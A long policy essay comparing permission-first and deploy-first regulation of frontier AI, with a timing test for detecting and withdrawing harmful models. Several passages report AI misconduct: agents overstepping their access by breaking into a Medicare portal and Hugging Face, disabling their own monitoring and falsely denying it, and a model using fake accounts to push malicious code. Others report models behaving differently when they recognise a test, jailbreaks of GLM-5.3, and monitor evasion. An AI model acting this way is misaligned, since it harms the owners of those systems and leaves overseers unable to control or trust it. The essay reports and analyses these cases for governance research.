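A harm from AI is easy to undo only if someone can withdraw the model and doing so stops the harm. If a hosted chatbot gives bad tax advice, the developer can correct it or switch it off, and people can file their returns again. If it has told someone how to make a nerve agent, the developer can still switch it off, but the person keeps the instructions. If an open-weight model gives bad tax advice, nobody can recall it, but people can still repair most of the harm.

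### Who can take a model back?

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours. A developer can also ban one user or block one kind of request, which disrupts other customers much less.

The developer of an open-weight model has few of these options. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that monitoring, filters and bans all require control over access to the model. A developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo this training. The safeguards on two recent Chinese models hardly hindered the institute's tests. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, as it sometimes did, the testers repeated the request.

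Something similar happened in 2026 with ARTEX, an open-source program that directs AI models through a cyberattack. Its stated purpose is to let organisations test their own security. It appeared in July, criminals were using it by August, and it was taken down from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), which summarises The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), reports that 8,427 ARTEX control panels were visible on the internet between June and late November, and that 90% of them first appeared in the data after the takedown. Some belong to researchers, and a scan may find an old installation late, but the takedown clearly did not stop people from using the program.

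Someone who steals a model's weights can do everything that someone who downloads an open model can, and has good reason to keep the theft secret, so the developer may not know there is a copy to recall. Theft usually gives the model to one group instead of the whole world, unless the thief publishes it. But that group could be a foreign intelligence service, which is more dangerous than most people who download models.

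A model used only inside the developer's company should be the easiest to withdraw, since the developer controls the computers and no customer depends on the model. But outsiders cannot see what it is doing, so they rely on the developer to notice a problem and act.

### A timing test

Suppose a harmful use of a model begins today. Let *d* be the time until someone detects it, *w* the time from detection until a withdrawal takes effect, and *p* the time until the permanent harm exceeds what society is willing to accept. Action after release works only if

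*d* + *w* < *p*.

The test has to depend on how much permanent harm society will accept, because almost every product does some to its first victims. For example, a thief can copy a medical record within minutes, and no court can restore the patient's privacy. If lawmakers accepted no permanent harm, they could never rely on withdrawing a product after release. They will presumably accept more stolen passwords than deaths in an epidemic.

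For a hosted model, *w* can be a few hours, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how quickly someone detects the harm. For an open-weight model, *w* has no upper limit, so the test fails unless people can repair the harm or stop it without touching the model, for example by fixing the software that attackers exploit.

Governments can also try to change these times. Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that the FBI wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically and to have a human approve payments. Automatic containment shortens the time an attacker has inside a network, and human approval makes it harder for an attacker who has broken in to steal a payment.

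### Fraud

Most harm from fraud can be undone because the victim can be repaid. Since October 2024, British banks have normally had to refund customers whom criminals trick into sending a payment, up to £85,000 per claim. The refund moves the loss to a firm that can afford it and has the means to look for fraud, though it does not recover the money from the criminal.

Larger frauds are harder to repair. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million in 15 transfers, after a video call in which every other participant was an AI-generated copy of a colleague. A human had approved every payment, so the FBI's advice would not have helped much, but a call to head office through a separate channel would have.

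Approval before release adds little protection against fraud, since honest businesses need the same writing skill as fraudsters. Banks and the police can act on fraud without knowing which model the criminal used.

### Cyberattacks

In late 2026, the evidence changed most on cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC blamed programs like ARTEX "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to hosted models. An attacker reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission in October.

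The FBI then warned on December 5 of campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement since at least October. It did not name victims or say how many incidents there were, but Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the main US civilian cyber agency had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

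Both agencies describe faster and cheaper versions of familiar attacks. The NCSC had not seen attackers exploit any new kinds of weakness, and it wrote that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. Defenders can also spot the attacks fairly easily, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier.

These attacks fail the timing test when the model is open. An attacker can copy data in minutes, but a government needs much longer to recognise a new pattern, and by then an open model cannot be withdrawn. The FBI dates malicious use of ARTEX to August or earlier but first issued an alert about it on November 13. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 3 experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found software flaws. Three weeks later the NCSC reported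 a rise since September. The two statements measure slightly different things, but together with the FBI's dates they suggest that *d* is two or three months.

The total damage has nevertheless been bearable so far, mainly because defenders can fix the software. Much therefore depends on how fast they do it. When a developer of open-source software publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the original flaw and attack people who have not updated yet. This used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox fixes to Claude Mythos Preview, the model it restricted in April, and the model built working exploits for eight of them without human help. It did the same for eight of 21 fixes to the core of Windows, without access to the source code.

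By October an open model could do similar work. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to build attacks from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The attacks targeted six Firefox releases, cost roughly $1,000 each and needed a single click from the victim. An organisation that installs updates once a month is therefore exposed in a way it was not a year ago. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours.

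Repairs last, though, so holding a model back for even a few months can permanently reduce the harm. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Glasswing partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it, and Anthropic is describing its own programme. Still, the Linux project alone fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, even predicts that defenders can now win "decisively". This seems plausible for a browser that updates itself, but much less so for a hospital scanner that nobody has updated in ten years.

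### Help with biological weapons

A model's part in a biological attack might end months before anyone is hurt, because the attacker could get its advice and then spend months in a laboratory before releasing a pathogen. The developer of a hosted model might notice the conversation and call the police. If it does not, or if the attacker uses an open model, the outbreak may be the first sign of the attack, and withdrawing the model then would not stop it. If the disease spreads easily, this would be one of the worst failures of the timing test.

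The probability is much less clear than the severity. In the most direct test so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

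This is good evidence that chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into virologists, but it doesn't rule out some help. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical single task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which covers anything from a hindrance to a large benefit. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who are more likely to succeed and may need help with different steps. Models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

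Only a regulator that steps in before release can act on the model in time. Short of a ban, it could allow hosted access with filters but forbid the developer to publish the weights, because filters are of little use once anyone can remove them. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can also check who is ordering what. These checks work whichever model an attacker used and wherever it came from, so they are worth having under either regime.

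### Agents that act outside their instructions

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June one of these agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that his government heard about it only in September.

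The attack on Hugging Face in July was more serious. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes it as a complete cyberattack carried out by a model that found previously unknown vulnerabilities on its own.

In principle, these cases should easily pass the timing test. The developer runs the agent on its own computers and can stop it in minutes, so *w* is close to zero. The difficulty is detection. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports two cases that OpenAI described on October 20. In both, agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to catch them, and one agent then falsely denied it. If an agent can do that, *d* may be long even when the developer is watching. The people affected may wait even longer, as Australia did.

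The published cases do not show how common such behaviour is, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish, other incidents may have gone unnoticed, and its agents must complete a vast number of tasks without trouble. The cases also do not show that OpenAI's agents are worse than those of a company that publishes nothing.

Whether the harm an agent causes can be undone depends as much on what it does with its access as on how soon someone stops it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but nobody can take back a sent email or a copied patient record. Developers can therefore reduce irreversible mistakes by having a person confirm any step that cannot be undone.

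### Slow dependence

People can also come to depend on a model so heavily that nobody dares to withdraw it. Suppose a tax office replaces 1,000 caseworkers with an AI system and after five years finds that the system treats some groups of taxpayers unfairly. The developer could switch it off the same day, but if new caseworkers need two years of training, the office would have to keep using the faulty system or do without one until they were ready.

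*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) compares AI with social media, which many people now worry harms children's mental health but which is so widespread that there is no simple way to regulate it. Gans recommends small trials, constant research into side effects, and changes to institutions and infrastructure that would make it easier to stop using AI. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on an analogy rather than measurement, and there is much less evidence of harmful dependence on AI than of hacking.

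Neither regime handles this well. No test before release could have shown the tax office's problem, which arose from its own staffing decisions. Liability requires a victim who can point to a fault, and there may be no such victim for years. Withdrawal gets harder every year. Rules for AI users would probably do more than rules for developers. For example, a government could require hospitals and tax offices to keep enough trained staff to work without the system for a few weeks, and to practise doing so.

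Open weights can't be recalled, which is their main danger in other cases but protects users here. AISI notes that they give users a dependable base that the provider can't change or discontinue. Fable's customers went without their model for 18 days in June, whereas a company running an open model on its own computers would have kept working.

### Where approval at release comes too late

A licence needed only at release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, and it would not prevent the theft of weights during training or testing. It may increase both dangers, because a developer waiting for a licence keeps a powerful model in-house for longer and will probably use it there.

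The internal models are also the most capable. In early December, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardest hacking exercise, in which testers had planted no flaw. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". Any developer testing a stronger model could suffer a worse version of the July incident before it applied to a regulator for permission to release that model.

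Requiring permission before internal use, as Amodei and others have proposed, would cover some of these cases. But the model would still have to be tested first, and the July attack happened during a test. At that stage, rules about how developers test and store models seem more useful than a decision about whether to permit the model. Such rules could require sealed test environments, protection of the weights against theft, monitoring that the agent cannot alter, and a short deadline for telling victims. A permissionless regime that relies on lawsuits would also fail in these cases, because a company can hide an internal incident or a theft from the people who would sue.

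### How far behind are open models?

Requiring approval in one country also doesn't stop releases in another. If the United States refuses to approve a model, an open model from another country may soon offer the same abilities to anyone, including Americans. How much a refusal achieves therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the latest estimate of the gap in general ability between open and closed models. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1, a publicly available closed model, had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026.

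Open models are further behind in hacking. AISI put the gap at four to seven months for models released up to June, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place GLM-5.3 just below the best closed models of April. Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones, which developers may have trained for.

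An average can also mislead about hacking, because an attacker needs only one strong model. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July a joint British and American study gave the open model Kimi K3 a score of 32.2% for cyberattack ability, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Any reassurance from that result would have lasted about three weeks. In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities and which beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one test of that skill.

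Fable 5.1 came out 64 days before the weights of Kimi, an equally capable Chinese model. If an American licence had required a 30-day review, that lead would have shrunk to 34 days. With a 90-day review, anyone could have downloaded Kimi 26 days before Fable 5.1 went on sale. These figures assume that Kimi's developer would have kept to its schedule. If it learns from American models after their release, the delay would have slowed it too.

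Foreign developers sometimes limit or delay releases voluntarily. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks for safety work and first gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay seems to have achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result fits AISI's findings on Z.ai's previous model.

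A national licence can therefore delay the spread of hacking ability by about half a year at present, and of general ability by less. The delay helps if defenders use the time, as some did with Glasswing. It helps much less against biological weapons, because no defence against them can protect everyone within a few months, as a software update can. To stop the spread altogether, the countries that can train such models would have to agree not to publish them. They might not have long to act after the first dangerous model appears. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Once dangerous models can run on such cards, an authority could no longer find misuse by looking for suspicious activity in large data centres.

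The same problem weakens the American arrangement of 2026. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the voluntary framework has so far not covered open-source models. If so, officials review models that developers can recall but not open-source models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

### The case for open release

Defenders of open release object that this argument leaves out the benefits. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues that outsiders can inspect an open model for hidden faults, adapt it to their own field and run it without sending private data to the developer. It adds that allowing only closed models at the frontier would make everyone who needs a capable model depend on a few large companies. The article accepts that an open model may be impossible to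 withdraw, but would still allow open release by default, perhaps after an outside evaluation. It would restrict release only on strong evidence of a risk that less restrictive measures cannot reduce.

Open models have security benefits. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself in July. Open models are also cheap, which matters to defenders with small budgets. AISI estimated that one long run of its simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with comparable closed models. But attackers pay the same prices, and a critic quoted by The Next Web doubts that defenders can keep up, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

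GLM-5.3 is probably the fairest test of the two sides, because it gave the public roughly what Anthropic had withheld in April. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports open models, wrote in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked. A wave of critical vulnerabilities that people called "Black October" followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it, and now thinks "fine" may understate a period of expensive turbulence. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, works only if the victim visits a website the attacker has set up.

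So far the record supports Lambert more than those who predicted disaster. Attacks have risen and responders are under strain, but public infrastructure still works. Three months is a short trial, though, and the two models that solved AISI's hardest exercise are well ahead of GLM-5.3. If open models continue to trail by six or seven months, one of them will reach that level in the summer of 2027. AISI cautions that past gaps do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

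His argument also doesn't apply to every danger. It relies on people repairing software faster than attackers can exploit it, and nobody can patch the human immune system that fast. The case for an outside check before a developer publishes weights is therefore strongest for biology, even if open release proves tolerable for hacking. Such a check achieves more than the same check on a hosted model because nobody controls a model after its weights are published.

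### Where permissionless rules are enough

A deploy-first regime is enough when someone notices the harm quickly, the developer can stop it, and money or a correction can fully repair the damage to the victims. Harm from a hosted model that gives bad advice, copies a publisher's books or buys the wrong flight meets these conditions, provided that the developer can pay. Most fraud meets them too. An approval process would delay these uses and catch few faults, because the faults appear sooner among real users than in a regulator's tests.

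The table applies the timing test to each harm.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | What catches it | What misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and mistaken payments | Mostly, through refunds | Payment checks, banks' duty to refund, liability | Approval, because the same skill serves honest users |
| Cyberattack with a hosted model | Stolen data: no. Further attacks: yes | Monitoring, bans and withdrawal, with fast patching | Liability, because victims rarely know which model the attacker used |
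| Cyberattack with an open model | The model is beyond recall, but defenders can fix the software | Fast patching; a check before publication buys months | Withdrawal; approval in one country, once another publishes |
| Help with biological weapons | No | Approval before release, refusal of open weights, checks on DNA orders | Liability and withdrawal; approval, if foreign open models have the same ability |
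| Agent misbehaving inside the developer's company | Depends on what it did | Sealed tests, independent monitoring, prompt reporting | Approval at release; lawsuits, if nobody learns of the incident |
| Agent misbehaving for a customer | Purchases and files: usually. Leaked data: no | Human confirmation of irreversible steps, withdrawal, liability | Approval, if the fault is rare in tests |
| Use of stolen weights | No, once the thief has a copy | Security rules during training and storage | Approval at release and withdrawal |
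| Slow dependence | Only at a high and rising cost | Trained staff, alternative suppliers, open weights | Approval, liability and, in practice, withdrawal |

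## Can a frontier model be approved the way a drug is?

Approval before release is the best protection against some severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, but only if the regulator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that let drug regulators do this. In 2024 they thought frontier AI might not yet meet them, though new policies or changes in the industry could alter that. The table shows the situation at the end of 2026.

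| Condition | Why drugs meet it | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Could a law create it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable product | A molecule stays the same | Mostly fails: developers and users keep changing models | Partly, by listing the changes that need a new application |
| Identifiable firms | Companies register patents and trials | Holds for leading developers, less so for firms that adapt their models | Yes, through registration |
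| Tests that measure the risk | Doctors know the likely side effects and can count them | Partly holds for dangerous skills, fails for behaviour and rare catastrophes | No, though it could speed up the research |
| Visible testing | Trials need hospitals and patients | Fails unless the developer lets outsiders in | Yes |
| Visible development | Unlisted drugs are hard to sell | Holds for large training runs, fails for later changes | Partly, and only at home |
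| Supporting industry and professions | A manageable number of firms, with doctors and insurers as further checks | Few firms, but hardly any outside checks | Partly, over years |

### A product that keeps changing

Patients who buy a drug take the same molecule as the patients in its trial, so a regulator can combine evidence from thousands of people. A model is much easier to change. Its developer can train it further, connect it to other software or let it use more computing power on each answer, and any of these can give it new abilities. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this makes it hard to say when a changed model counts as a new one, or whether a fault in one version is a reason to worry about another. Ball expects the problem to grow, writing in Hyperdimensional that models may one day update their weights daily or even in real time, with a different version for each user.

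Lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by how much computing power their training took, which can miss capable models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that worked through problems before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding but would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a Californian bill of the same year. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a model's computing total should include failed training runs or the computing used to produce artificial training data. Two states could answer differently, and a developer could use the ambiguity to stay just under the threshold.

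A law could settle some of this by listing the changes that need a new application. For a hosted model, the regulator could approve the whole service, including its filters and tools. This doesn't work for open weights, because anyone can change the model and few people would apply for approval.

The firms are easier to identify than the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to know them all. Companies that build products on someone else's model are harder to track. They may set their own safeguards, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that they have the staff or the inside information to test a model as thoroughly as its developer can. In medicine, licensed doctors control this stage between the developer and the user.

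### How well do the tests predict harm?

Drug regulators usually know what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, so researchers have standard ways to measure the damage and know what it can lead to. The most severe harms from AI have no such history. People can name some of them but cannot reliably estimate how likely they are, and testers tend to study dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis included no scenario with a bad enough fall in house prices.

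Current tests measure a model's skills better than they predict harm. A tester can set two models the same hacking exercise and compare the results. Success shows that a model has the skill, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill, because users may later get more out of the model. Tests therefore give stronger grounds for refusing a model than for approving one. Even a proven skill may not justify a refusal if rival models already have it, as Anthropic said of the jailbreak that took Fable offline.

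*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' skills, at least those that matter for AI research, are also getting harder to measure. One general difficulty is that a test is of little use once the best models can solve nearly all of it.

It is even harder to predict what a model will do when nobody has asked it to cause harm. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR reviewed the argument in October in Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to their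 training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

A regulator relying on this evidence would probably have made the right decision in July, but for a reason that may not apply to the next model. In the same way, a drug could pass its trial because the dose was too low to hurt anyone. The review was fairly light, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and better access might have made METR more confident. But examples in that version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

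METR has also disputed Anthropic's evidence on a different danger, that AI could speed up research too much. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. If a developer and a well-informed reviewer can disagree about this, a regulator could easily face the same dispute over a licence.

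Unlike a drug, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested.

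According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they recognised the test, the result is poor evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use. A regulator would need to know which explanation is right, and the two organisations that know the case best have not settled it.

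Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, found that methods for anticipating misuse by people are also immature. A law can fund better tests and make developers cooperate with them, but it cannot guarantee that the research will succeed.

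### Can anyone see the tests?

Developers can test their models in private, and they do not always know what happened in their own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it.

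Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed some records, which contained the fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The outside review therefore helped before it began, because preparing for it led Anthropic to recheck its records.

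Access for outsiders has improved since. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team has, and kept no veto over the risk analysis they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the lighter review that METR released the same month, but it removed nothing.

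The public still sees much less than the reviewers do. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. This is a reasonable worry, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. A regulator with a legal right of access could examine the evidence in confidence, and a developer could not withdraw its cooperation after a bad review.

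Even drug regulators lose track of some tests. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises, or 31%.

### Can anyone see the development?

A secret medicine is hard to sell because insurers and doctors deal only with products they can identify. Training a frontier model from scratch is also hard to hide, at least from the data centre's owner, because it takes so much computing power. A law could therefore require data centres to report it. But adapting an existing model takes far less computing power, and Ball expects today's most demanding capabilities to need much less within 18 months. Reports from data centres would then miss more and more of the models that matter.

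They would also miss models trained abroad. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for medicine, because the harm can spread across borders. They find an encouraging precedent in European countries, which long had looser drug rules than the United States but moved towards the American standard instead of competing to be the most lenient.

Carpenter and Ezell saw two main obstacles to approving models the way drugs are approved: the difficulty of enforcing tests and restrictions and, perhaps more important, the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk. Enforcement looks more feasible now than it did in 2024, since METR's work shows that outsiders can examine a developer closely. There has been less progress in establishing signs of catastrophic risk.

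Drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The American law of 1906 let officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale but gave them no veto over new drugs. Later rules depended on advances in pharmacology and statistics. Carpenter and Ezell would like AI regulators to learn from lighter rules in a similar way, but concede that this could fail if the worst harm comes early.

### Who would run the tests?

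An AI regulator would need few staff compared with financial regulators in the US, which employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But it would need people with rare skills. Ball reports that in 2026 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hired a director who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and senior officials fired him within days. Ball was writing in June, soon after the stop-work order, so CAISI may have recovered since.

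Britain's AISI has shown more expertise, for example in its comparisons of hacking ability. But it tested Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's hacking safeguards off, which is how the model reached a real project. AISI says no harm resulted, but the incident shows that even a skilled tester can create the danger it is trying to measure. Neither body can refuse a release, so neither has experience making that decision.

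### A safety argument instead of a fixed test

If no standard test is good enough, a regulator could ask the developer to argue that its model is safe. In such an argument, which engineers call a safety case, the developer breaks its conclusion into claims and gives evidence for each, and a reviewer looks for the weakest claim. Anthropic has tried something close to this. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low but not fully negligible, and published their argument with reviews by METR and by colleagues.

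The August 2026 report has a more elaborate structure. Anthropic claims, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. It supports the second claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. If a new model recognises tests more often, a reviewer can see that the alignment tests are now weaker evidence and ask whether the other evidence is enough. The report lists this as one of its limitations.

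A safety case can still mislead if its parts fail together. Suppose a developer estimates a 5% chance that a model has a hidden harmful aim and a 20% chance that monitoring would fail to stop it. If these are independent, the risk is

0.05 × 0.2 = 1%.

But a model that can hide its aim from testers may also be good at evading monitors. If monitoring failed to stop such a model 80% of the time, the risk would be 4%. Anthropic makes some allowance for this by calling its safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one from undetected misalignment throughout a model.

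The approach suits a changing technology better than a fixed list of tests does, and it can cover models that a company uses only internally. But it depends on the same uncertain evidence, and the developer writes the argument. A regulator would need reviewers who can find faults in that argument and the power to reject it if it is weak. METR has shown in its reviews that it can find such faults, but it has no power to reject a developer's argument.

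### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would have regulators focus mainly on the company rather than the model. The rules could apply to any company that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. Officials would examine how the company guards its secrets, supervises its staff and uses its own models, as well as what it releases. American regulators already treat banks and insurers this way, partly because those companies' products change so quickly.

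This avoids much of the argument over what counts as a new model, and it also covers internal use, where the July attack on Hugging Face began. METR already tried something similar for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it assess the risk from AI agents working inside their companies. A spending threshold would miss a small firm that made a dangerous model cheaply, so lawmakers would still need some rules for models or their uses, as Ball and Ramakrishnan accept.

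In his 2026 essay, Ball adds independent auditors to the plan. A federal agency or council would license private organisations to inspect the largest developers, perhaps with separate auditors for hacking, biology and the use of AI to build better AI. He thinks private auditors could pay experts more than the government can, buy computing power faster and win more trust abroad. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, contains a similar system.

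How strict this would be depends on what happens to a company that fails the audit. If developers needed a certificate to operate, this would be a permission-first regime for companies. If a certificate brought only protection from lawsuits or access to government contracts, a developer could refuse the audit and release its model anyway.

Critics object that the auditors would only check whether companies follow their own rules. Ball calls this legitimate, but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the leading developers are best placed to try, and that there is little time to wait for something better. After a few years inside the companies, the auditors might know enough to write the standards themselves.

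Anthropic's record shows why the objection matters. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses complaints by the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, among them that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that the company wrote a weaker framework for legal compliance, with no binding rules on internal use. Amodei defends both changes as necessary for flexibility. Whoever is right, an auditor who checked only for compliance could have passed the company both before and after it loosened its rules.

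Ball's reply is a good reason to start with the companies' rules, but it does little to justify letting companies change them freely. A law could require developers to get an auditor's consent before loosening a rule, and require auditors to judge whether the rules are adequate as well as whether the company follows them. METR has already done some of this by judging whether Anthropic's evidence supported the company's conclusions. Cotra doubts that the field is ready for formal audits, because companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. She wants them to publish more of their evidence first, so that outsiders can work out what a good standard would be.

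### What would the US Constitution allow?

An American licensing law would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, think such a law could survive (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025). They expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the model's weights, which are instructions to a machine. The Supreme Court has not decided whether software is speech.

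If a court treated a licence as a restraint on speech, the law would need clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. That burden would rule out a main feature of drug approval, which is that doubt counts against the applicant. The government could avoid these requirements if a court accepted that the rules concern how a model operates, regardless of the ideas it expresses. That argument would be harder to make about a test of whether a model gives out instructions for a biological weapon, because the test depends on the content of the text. Courts would then ask whether the rule was narrowly drawn to serve a compelling purpose. Mark and Scher think preventing such weapons could count as a compelling purpose, since the Supreme Court has upheld limits on speech that might help terrorists, even without proof that an attack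 was imminent.

They also think an agency would need a new act of Congress to license models. A compulsory version of the current American framework would be vulnerable because its standards are secret. Even under a well-drafted statute, the rules might not keep up, because American agencies usually have to follow lengthy procedures to change them.

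## What should trigger a move to permission-first?

Lawmakers could help regulation keep pace with new models by deciding in advance which events, called triggers, will bring in stricter rules. The trigger in 2026 was unplanned. Mythos proved very good at finding security flaws, and officials then looked for a law they could use.

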